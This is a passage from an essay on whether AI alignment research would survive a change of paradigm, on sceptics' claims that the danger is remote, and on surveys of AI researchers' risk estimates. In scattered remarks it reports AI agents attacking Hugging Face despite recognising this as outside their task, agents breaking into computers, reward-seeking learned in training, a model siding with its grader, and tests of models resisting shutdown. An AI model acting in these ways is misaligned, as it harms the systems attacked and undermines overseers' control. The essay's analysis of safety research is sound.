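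Christiano also estimated a limit on how much more effective safety researchers would be if they knew how AI will be built. Suppose that every possible design would need a completely different approach to alignment, and that the likeliest design has a 40 per cent chance of being the real one. Someone who works on that design has a 40 per cent chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as effective. The limit would be much higher if there were dozens of equally likely designs, but Christiano thought that only a few large choices of architecture could matter that much. The limit is also an average, so a researcher who guesses wrong may achieve almost nothing.

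Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had a different objection. They thought that nobody could align prosaic AI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to prove that a problem has no solution, and that a proof would be valuable because people would know they had to rely on coordination instead.

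Alignment researchers disagree about how long their methods need to last. Some are certain the paradigm will change before superintelligence. Others answer that the methods only have to work until AI systems can take over the research from people, which may happen first. Sceptics reply that people would then have to judge whether the AI's research will hold up when AI is built in new ways, and that they could easily accept work that merely looks good. This objection seems right about a plan to hand over everything at once, but not every piece of safety research has to make such a plan work. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* argues that methods that help up to a known breaking point are still worth having, especially if people understand the breaking point.

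### Which problems and solutions carry over

When cars replaced horses, the manure problem went away because it came from the horse itself. Collisions continued because people were still moving heavy things through crowded streets. Similarly, some problems in AI come from how a system is built, and others come from the job people want it to do.

Glitch tokens are a problem that a change in how AI is built could remove. They are odd strings of text that make certain language models behave strangely because of how those models divide text into pieces. An AI that did not divide text this way would not have them. Badly specified objectives would remain a problem, because they can arise whenever people give a goal to a system that is good at finding ways to meet it. Wiener described this problem in 1960, and much of the early writing about it was about symbolic AI or older kinds of machine learning.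 It has since appeared in language models.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems. A system may cause side effects, or it may collect its reward without doing what its designer wanted. Human supervision may be too expensive to provide often enough. A system may do harm while it explores, or go wrong in situations unlike those it learned from. The paper is about machine learning, but almost anything that learns to pursue an objective would face these problems.

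Traffic lights are a poor example for Gauthier's point about solutions, because the first one went up when traffic was still horse-drawn, outside the Houses of Parliament in December 1868. A railway engineer adapted it from railway signals, and a policeman operated it by hand until a gas leak blew it up less than a month later. The gas lantern was a dead end, but a signal for stopping each stream of traffic in turn was just as useful for cars, and a policeman in Salt Lake City built an electric version in 1912. Airbags, however, did have to wait for the car.

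Gauthier accepted that the most philosophical safety research would survive a change of paradigm, but he was unsure about technical work. Debate may be an example of technical work that would survive. In this 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the method assumes that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. That assumption may be wrong, but it is about arguments, so its truth would not depend on how the AI systems are designed.

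A solution that meets Gauthier's standard can still fail when systems become more capable, even if the paradigm stays the same. Under a MIRI research agenda, Taylor (2016), a solution must still apply to machine-learning systems much more capable than those of the time. This excludes solutions that depend on a system not knowing some fact it could discover, or not thinking of a particular strategy.

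### When to bet on today's methods

Suppose that a research project which relies on today's methods will be worth 100 if the paradigm lasts until AI becomes dangerous, and 20 if it doesn't, because people will keep some skills and general lessons. A more abstract project, neutral between paradigms, will be worth 50 either way. If p is the chance that the paradigm lasts, the expected worth of the first project is

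100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p.

This equals 50 when p is 0.375. Anyone who gives today's paradigm more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting should therefore prefer the project that relies on it, even if they think the paradigm probably won't last.

The meta-induction can give a rough value for p. If a change is equally likely every year, and a paradigm lasts m years on average, the chance that the current one is still in use after t years is e^(−t/m). Ord's median date for dangerous AI is 2038, which makes t about 12.

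| Average life of a paradigm | Chance that today's lasts 12 years | Expected worth of the project on today's methods | Worth of the neutral project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% | 44 | 50 |
| 20 years | 55% | 64 | 50 |
| 30 years | 67% | 74 | 50 |

In this model the two projects are equal when t is about 0.98m, so work on today's methods is the better choice if the danger will arrive within roughly one average paradigm lifetime. Even taken at face value, the history of failed paradigms is therefore a reason to abandon present methods only for people who expect a long wait or very rapid changes.

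The result depends on the invented values. If a change of paradigm would make the first project worthless, as Gauthier feared, the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. The neutral project's value of 50 may also be too high, because abstract research can easily take longer than the time available. If it is 25 instead, the break-even chance falls to 6.25 per cent.

The hundredth team on a popular method probably adds less than the first team on a neglected one, so the field has reason to spread its effort even when one method looks best. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended backing groups that make different assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble present AI. People who expect a close resemblance have reason to experiment on current systems, while those who expect less resemblance have more reason to work from first principles or look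 for other designs that would be safe. Krakovna valued MIRI's controversial research partly because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also pointed out that tests on current systems may teach general lessons even if later systems are different.

Spreading effort across projects protects a field only if they would not all fail together, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* raises the question of whether alignment methods would. Methods that read a network's internal activity share an obvious weakness, since they could all fail if future AI had no comparable network to read. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue of the field, lists 44 outputs on one such method, sparse coding, which breaks the activity down into concepts that people can interpret. The catalogue also lists seven outputs from an agenda motivated by this weakness.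 Its researchers expect that such tools would not transfer to, say, hardware modelled on the brain, so they try to infer a system's goals in a way that does not depend on what the system runs on.

### Gauthier's list after eight years

Eight years is a short time to test a forecast about decades, but the way AI is built changed a lot in that time. In 2018 many safety researchers pictured an agent that starts from nothing and learns by trial and error in a game or a simulated world. Today's agents start as networks trained to predict text and are then trained with reinforcement learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination as the main current paradigm for agents based on language models. Gauthier's nine features have fared as follows.

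| Feature of machine learning in 2018 | Language-model agents now |
|---|---|
| Engineers train a system, then release it | Mostly holds. The network usually stays fixed after release, though agents can keep notes and use what they read |
| Reinforcement learning, with decisions in separate steps | Holds, as a stage after text prediction |
| By default, the world stays the same and examples are independent | Holds as an assumption, though it is false wherever other agents are learning too |
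| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | Holds in form. Each step picks one piece of text from a fixed vocabulary |
| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | Gone. Agents write and run their own programs |
| Learning by gradients, meaning many small adjustments that reduce error | Holds |
| Models with a fixed number of adjustable values | Holds |
| Separate tasks or objectives | Partly holds. Training uses graded tasks, but users set tasks that nobody listed |
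| Probabilistic inference as the framework for learning | Partly holds. Models give probabilities for the next piece of text but seldom calculate explicitly with them |

Six of the features on Gauthier's list still hold, two hold in part and one no longer does. He expected most of them to go within decades, and that may still happen. He also warned that any such list was "bound to look silly in hindsight", and his does omit the largest change, because it did not include learning from scratch.

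The problem of specifying rewards depended less on the paradigm than Gauthier supposed. He thought it would matter only while several items on the list held, including the designer's advance knowledge of what each action does. Designers no longer have that knowledge, yet the problem has grown, because an agent that can write its own programs has many more unintended ways to earn reward. The reward-seeking results of 2026 suggest that training can teach such an agent to look for them.

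This was a fairly small change, however, because developers still train networks with gradients and rewards. Safety work that survived it might not survive a change that removed either one.

### Learning from human preferences

One piece of mid-term work from Gauthier's time became standard practice. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent when nobody can write down the objective. Krakovna gives the example of a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

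e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

The agent then trains with reinforcement learning, using the score as its reward. People keep comparing new clips, and the scores improve as the agent does.

This procedure needs only a person who can tell better from worse and a system that learns from reward, so developers could move it from simulated robots to language models by replacing the pairs of clips with pairs of written answers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, now work on adjusting models based on their outputs, which includes this method and later ones derived from it.

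This is good evidence against the paradigm objection, since supervising reward-based learning was one of Gauthier's own examples of mid-term work. But companies had a commercial reason to keep the method, because it makes models more useful to customers, and they may have no such reason to keep other safety work. The method also trains a system to produce what people approve of, and approval is a poor guide once people can no longer judge the output. Its success with chatbots is therefore weak evidence that it would control a superintelligence.

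### Gridworlds

Also in 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of small tests in which an agent moves around a grid. Each test gives the agent a reward and keeps a hidden score of how safely it behaves. In one, an interruption may freeze the agent on its way to the goal, but the agent can press a button to disable the interruption. The designers called the tests minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in the real world.

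Researchers have largely moved on from gridworld tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists no research agenda devoted to them, but many for testing language models directly. The reasoning behind the gridworlds suited an algorithm that learned each task from scratch. But a language model might fail in a grid because it is bad at keeping track of squares, or pass because it has read about the test.

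The questions lasted better than the grids. The catalogue includes tests of whether language models resist being shut down, which the button was also meant to test, and of whether they can tell a test from real use. The grids had helped people state a problem that they would meet again, even though Gauthier was right that particular tools can become obsolete quickly.

### The theory of highly reliable agents

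MIRI's main research programme was the most abstract of the three, so on Gauthier's reasoning a change of paradigm should have affected it least. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as an agent design that will reliably pursue a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. MIRI called this highly reliable agent design. Its researchers wanted, for example, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that would take too much computation to work out, and a theory of how an agent should decide when copies of it face the same choice.

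Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the programme in 2017. The best case he could find for it was that people who don't understand how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. MIRI endorsed most of this and compared such mistakes to a small decision in the design of the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose a way to mark the end of a piece of text that has caused security holes ever since.

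Dewey was still doubtful, because he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone to fix or design a real AI system, and few AI researchers supported the programme. He gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He then cut this to 10 per cent, because he thought that training systems to reason from human examples and feedback would probably leave little for it to contribute. Much of that 10 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of the day. The programme was therefore partly a hedge against a change in how AI is built, and he still wanted someone to fund it.

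The programme at MIRI ended in 2024 because AI was advancing too quickly, a reason Gauthier had not considered. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The institute parted with its Agent Foundations team, whose members planned to continue as independent researchers. The existing paradigm had moved too fast for the theory, which is the opposite of what the paradigm objection would predict. MIRI now focuses on persuading governments and the public that frontier AI development should stop.

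Researchers still use some of the programme's ideas, though the programme itself has ended. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee gives the personal view that many of the team's ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. The Google team's paper is better evidence, since an employee is not a neutral judge. Meulemans and colleagues begin with the difficulty that two agents trying to predict each other must each model something that is modelling them, and so on without end. They use reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015 that lets agents reason consistently about others as powerful as themselves, and they adopt the MIRI researchers' idea of treating an agent as part of the world it reasons about. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else. When two copies of such an agent each choose between cooperating and betraying the other, each can treat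 its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so has a reason to cooperate.

The paper is theoretical and does not provide the practical success that Dewey was looking for. But how copies of an agent behave towards one another now matters in practice, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

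## Does needing a new paradigm put the danger far off?

The prospect of a new paradigm also supports an argument about time:

1. Language models cannot become human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI will therefore require a new paradigm.
3. The danger is therefore remote.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) goes through all three steps: it lists things current models do badly, calls the prospect of general intelligence and superintelligence "remote", and concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to make such systems safe. Its only estimate of the wait is LeCun's 2024 remark that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". That range is too wide to show whether people should already be preparing or could leave the danger alone for a while.

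### What the sceptics think is missing

LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks that predicting the next piece of text, as language models do, works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but not for most of the physical world. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk he gave in Seoul that October. His example was driving, which a teenager can learn in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. (Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, within limits.)

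LeCun wants to build systems around a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. Such a system could compare several plans before acting on one. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

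Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a different complaint in September 2025. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He also said that they have no goals, and that without a goal no action counts as better or worse. He wants an agent that learns throughout its life from its actions, observations and rewards. Animals already learn this way, and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

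Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. He last made the case after the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but doubts that the method will work on much else. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and they relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for it. Biology and business have no equivalent way of checking an answer. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, had been less certain in October about new mathematical results from OpenAI. He wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards general intelligence or might have no use outside mathematics,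 and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

These are serious criticisms, but some fit older systems better than current ones. Sutton's point about goals applies to training on text, but less clearly to the reinforcement learning that now follows it. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 was more inclined to side with its grader after reinforcement learning. A reply on LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism, in which language models can never do one thing because they lack another.

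Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then have it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing makes this impossible. He expects it to fail because researchers who build in human knowledge have always become attached to it, and others with more scalable methods have then overtaken them. This claim about how researchers behave may be right, but it does not show that the machines have a limit.

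Sutton and LeCun also don't give dates that would justify putting off safety work. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton said in July that his proposed design cannot be built yet and that general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. LeCun said at Brown that within five years people might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. He thinks the remaining work will almost certainly be harder than anyone expects, as it has been for 70 years. If preparation takes ten years, Sutton's range is a reason to start now.

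LeCun also has other reasons for not worrying. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him saying that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed their enclosure badly. The enclosure was certainly bad, but METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

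### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni polled in 2016. Its best-known result, quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser name for human-level AI. The survey appeared in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, including Etzioni and Russell, that had begun work in the summer of 2024. Of the 475 people who responded, about 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

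The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which themes to answer questions about. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the questions on AGI was in that range, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

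It's also unclear what the respondents doubted. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described the question as about adding computing power and data to current models. Brookings took it to be about systems that predict the next word. The survey's phrase could cover everything AI researchers were doing at the time, including methods that had only just appeared. Models that reason at length before answering were so new that the AAAI report referred to them as "so-called 'large reasoning models'" and listed them among attempts to overcome the weaknesses of language models.

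Developers have since made reinforcement learning a larger part of training, and they now run models as agents. A respondent who expected plain text prediction to stall could say that these additions are the new approach AI needed. Someone else could call them the old approaches on a larger scale, in which case the progress since 2025 is evidence against the majority's view. The 76 per cent figure could therefore mean that AI needs a small change, which has partly happened, or a large one, which has not begun.

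The same difficulty arises with the questions on reasoning, where 61.8 per cent of those who answered thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. This gives Marcus less support than it seems to, because the Riemann proof shows that a language model can get a symbolic part by using one as a tool, with no new kind of network.

The survey result contains no date, and people who doubt scaling can still worry about AI. One example is Russell, who is critical of the huge investment in scaling, according to TechSpot.

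### How much would have to change

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how large a change AGI would require. He pictures AI designs as an evolutionary tree, in which any two chatbots share a recent ancestor, while a chatbot and a very different kind of neural network share only a distant one. The size of the change depends on how far back AGI branches off. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. LeCun would keep deep learning and drop language models, and Marcus would combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

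Alexander turns this into years using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was introduced nine years ago, in 2017, so the rule suggests another nine years until an advance of the same size. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests 16 years until an advance of that size.

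He also gives a 25 per cent chance of a much shorter wait. The rule treats the present as a random moment in the gap between two landmarks. There is then a one in four chance that the present lies in the last quarter of the gap, and if it does, the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already gone. That is three years for an advance like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. More generally, if the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the chance of the next one within t years is

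t / (a + t).

Alexander calculates the rows for 2017 and 2010. The table applies his rule to his other landmarks, using 1955 for "1950s", and adds the chance of a comparable advance by 2038, Ord's median date for dangerous AI.

| Last advance of the size required | Years ago | 25% chance by | Even chance by | Chance by 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that write out their reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 | 86% |
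| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 2027 | 2030 | 75% |
| Transformers and language models (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 57% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 43% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 17% |
| Neural networks (about 1955) | 71 | 2050 | 2097 | 14% |

So someone can be certain that language models will never become AGI and still, by this rule, put the chance of the necessary advance by 2038 anywhere from 14 to 86 per cent, because the need for a new paradigm doesn't determine which row to use.

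The people looking for the new paradigm don't describe it as a change on the scale of the 1950s. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method he already has. Sutton has just founded a company to build such systems, so he has a reason to sound hopeful. But anyone who cites him as an authority on what language models lack can't also cite him as evidence that the remedy is generations away.

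### Whether past gaps predict the next one

The gaps between Alexander's landmarks are about 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They average about 14 years but vary widely, and a forecaster using his rule during the longest gap would have done badly. In 1968, a year after the first networks with several layers, the rule would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1969 and only about a 2 per cent chance of a wait as long as the real one, which lasted until 2010. In 2009, it would have given an even chance by 2051, and deep learning arrived the following year. A rule that uses only the time since the last landmark will unavoidably make such errors. Its forecasts tend to be too early just after an advance and too late just before one.

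Alexander also chose the landmarks himself, knowing what they had led to. He leaves out backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. Including it would split the 43-year gap into 19 and 24 years. The gaps seem to shrink towards the present, but few people would consider the 2024 step as important as the invention of neural networks, and recent advances may look bigger now than they will in 2050.

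The more important problem is that the list records how often anything important turned up. If AGI requires one particular ability, the wait may be much longer. Sutton, for example, considers continual learning essential, which is the ability to go on learning new tasks without losing the old ones. AI100, a Stanford project that reports on the state of the field, noted in 2021 that researchers had already worked on this for decades. If they have now worked on it for 35 years, Alexander's rule gives an even chance of a solution only by 2061, though still a 25 per cent chance by 2038.

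Alexander expects progress to be faster than his rule predicts, and calls the rule a useful upper bound. He accepts that the easy discoveries come first, but argues that fields also gain researchers over time, which tends to keep the interval between advances about constant. He also argues that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate. But "upper bound" is too strong, given what happened after 1967.

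He also argues, independently of the landmarks, that companies don't need a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the existing alternatives, after which progress resumes where it left off. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. There is money to try them, since AMI Labs has raised more than a billion dollars, but money can't guarantee that any of them will succeed.

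### AI that helps with the search

In 2025, Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, but that claim quickly became outdated. Within about a year, METR was using agents for most of its analysis of the Hugging Face evidence, although they were error-prone, and a model had helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

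Language models could shorten the search for their own replacement by building a tool that speeds up the research. Suppose the search would take 16 years at the present pace, but after four years AI makes the remaining work three times as fast. The search then takes 4 + 12/3 = 8 years. The saving is smaller if some of the work can't be sped up. If half of the remaining 12 years is spent waiting for robots to gain real-world experience, the search takes 4 + 6 + 6/3 = 12 years. Sutton's own programme has this bottleneck. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) describes Sutton's plan for robots tough enough to learn by trial and error for months at a time, much as infants spend years learning to walk and grasp.

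It is less clear that AI can supply the new idea itself. Marcus noted two days after the Riemann proof that nobody had yet drawn a new concept or general lesson from it. But he says AI does well in mathematics because a machine can check the answer, and that is true of much AI research too. A researcher can train a small network in a new way and measure whether it learns better. Agents can do this thousands of times, although the Hugging Face case is a warning about what they may do when only the score matters.

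### An unfamiliar machine

If a new paradigm arrives, safety researchers will know less about it than about language models, even if some of their present work carries over. They might also have little time to study it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander points out that companies spent most of that time building computing power, which they now have. A company convinced in 2030 that a new design would work could train a very large version almost at once.

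Some current safety checks might not work on Sutton's proposed agent. Because it would never stop learning, it could pass its safety tests before release and then start to behave differently. METR had written reasoning to read after the Hugging Face attack, but investigators of Sutton's agent might not, because a system that learns from actions and rewards need not write anything down. Sutton also wants to give his agent a goal to pursue in the world, which he says language models lack, and its designers could specify that goal badly.

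LeCun would answer that his design should be safer than today's agents, because a system that can predict the consequences of its actions can reject the harmful ones. That is plausible for accidental damage. But a world model would also make an agent better at carrying out a bad objective, so the design's safety depends on what the system uses its predictions for.

### What a sceptic has to show

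The danger is remote only if it depends on abilities that language models lack. A system that can't drive a car or learn from a surprise may still break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did, or help someone design a weapon. A sceptic who says that AI can't threaten everyone without a world model, or without continual learning, needs to explain which step towards a catastrophe would fail without it. Marcus is right to demand a careful account of how AI could kill everyone, and the sceptic's explanation should be just as careful.

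The missing ability must also be one that developers can't add to existing systems in the way that they added reinforcement learning and Alpöge added Lean. And there must be some reason to think the search will be slow even with far more researchers, money and AI assistance than before. Researchers have spent decades on continual learning, which is some evidence of this. Better evidence would be a test of the missing ability on which systems had not improved for years, even as they improved in every other way.

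A general appeal to the history of AI is not enough to show that the necessary advance is unlikely to come soon. On Alexander's rule, the chance of it coming within 20 years is below 5 per cent only if the last advance of that size happened more than 380 years ago, and AI research has existed for about 70 years.

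## What AI researchers believe about the risk

The second argument in the out-of-touch objection begins with the premise that most AI researchers are not worried about a catastrophe. Several teams have checked this by asking researchers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Bostrom later pooled the groups' forecasts in *Superintelligence*. On average, respondents put the chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But 72 of the 170 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, so they already took the idea seriously, and only 29 came from the list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Etzioni reached more eminent people in 2016 but asked them only about dates. Neither poll could show what ordinary researchers thought about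 the danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run much larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest one with published results, which took place in October 2023. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal two years later. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

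The team asked all the respondents to assume that unaided machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents then gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The team also asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

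| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

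Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high. This is partly because different people answered the two questions. Most people also give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once more than half of them say 10 or higher. The share who did so was 47 per cent for AI in general and 51 per cent for loss of control. The medians show the rough size of researchers' estimates, but the difference between 5 and 10 means little.

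These figures also hide a very wide range of answers. For the general extinction question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Many optimists and pessimists also saw some chance of the opposite extreme. In the survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

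The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent between the last two surveys. In that time ChatGPT appeared and the heads of the leading companies signed their extinction warning, so researchers in general don't seem to have become more alarmed along with the public. But the share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

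In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 researchers asked said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents were thinking of the general public's concerns. If so, a researcher could think most public fears are confused and still believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

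AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace said the results were still to come. The published figures therefore predate models that reason at length and were collected well before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether the worried were more likely to reply

Most of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and the results would mislead if worried researchers were keener to answer. Suppose that a share s of the respondents are worried, and that worried people are k times as likely as others to reply. The share of worried people among everyone invited is then

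s / (s + k(1 − s)).

In January 2024, Paul Christiano discussed whether worried researchers had been more likely to reply, in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the results. About 40 per cent of respondents had given at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar. Christiano pointed out that if such people were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 20 per cent (more exactly, 18). He thought a threefold bias was implausibly large, because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI.

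In the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median answer was 5 per cent, and 58 per cent of respondents gave 5 per cent or more. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share among researchers would be half, and any larger bias would put the true median below 5 per cent. A bias of that size is easy to imagine. But even if they were three times as likely to reply, nearly a third of researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, which is far more than a fringe.

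Grace sets out the evidence against a large bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk and offered payment, typically $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about 10 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5 per cent. These respondents are unlikely to have filled in a long survey out of fear of AI.

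Some of the biases Grace found would make the published figures too low. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk. Women also replied less often, but they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

Strong self-selection can raise estimates of the risk, as an audience at Harvard shows. Before a public event on the subject, people there answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. The wording and date also differed, so self-selection may not account for the whole gap, but the AI Impacts sample was plainly less self-selected for worry than the Harvard audience.

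### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), distrust surveys that ask researchers for probabilities. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

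The team kept 4,260 responses, and 3,718 of them included an answer to this question. They read the answers and sorted them into categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. These are some of the results.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
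| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The 3 per cent figure became the survey's best-known result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But no worry came close to a majority. With about 50 categories, an average one would get only 2 or 3 per cent of the answers. By the same reasoning, the survey would suggest that researchers are not concerned about misinformation or jobs either.

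The share with a worry of this kind also depends on how answers were categorised. Someone who most feared losing control of advanced AI might have been counted under "alignment and control", and including that category would raise the share to as much as 7 per cent. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate for their UCL survey as 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts gives it as 4 per cent, because they count different people. About 7,600 people, or 7.6 per cent of those invited, began the survey, but only 4.3 per cent of those invited ended up in the final data. AI Impacts' 15 per cent response rate for its own survey includes everyone who entered any answers, so 7.6 per cent is the fairer comparison. The UCL survey offered no payment and had a broader sample, including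 scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

Some 87 per cent of the UCL respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Tech Brew (2025) reports that those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, so expecting very capable AI did not necessarily make people afraid of it.

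### How both results can be true

Suppose that 100 researchers take both surveys and hold the following views.

| Researchers | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Greatest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Hype, bias or privacy |
| 20 | 5% | Misinformation |
| 35 | 15% | Malicious use or jobs |
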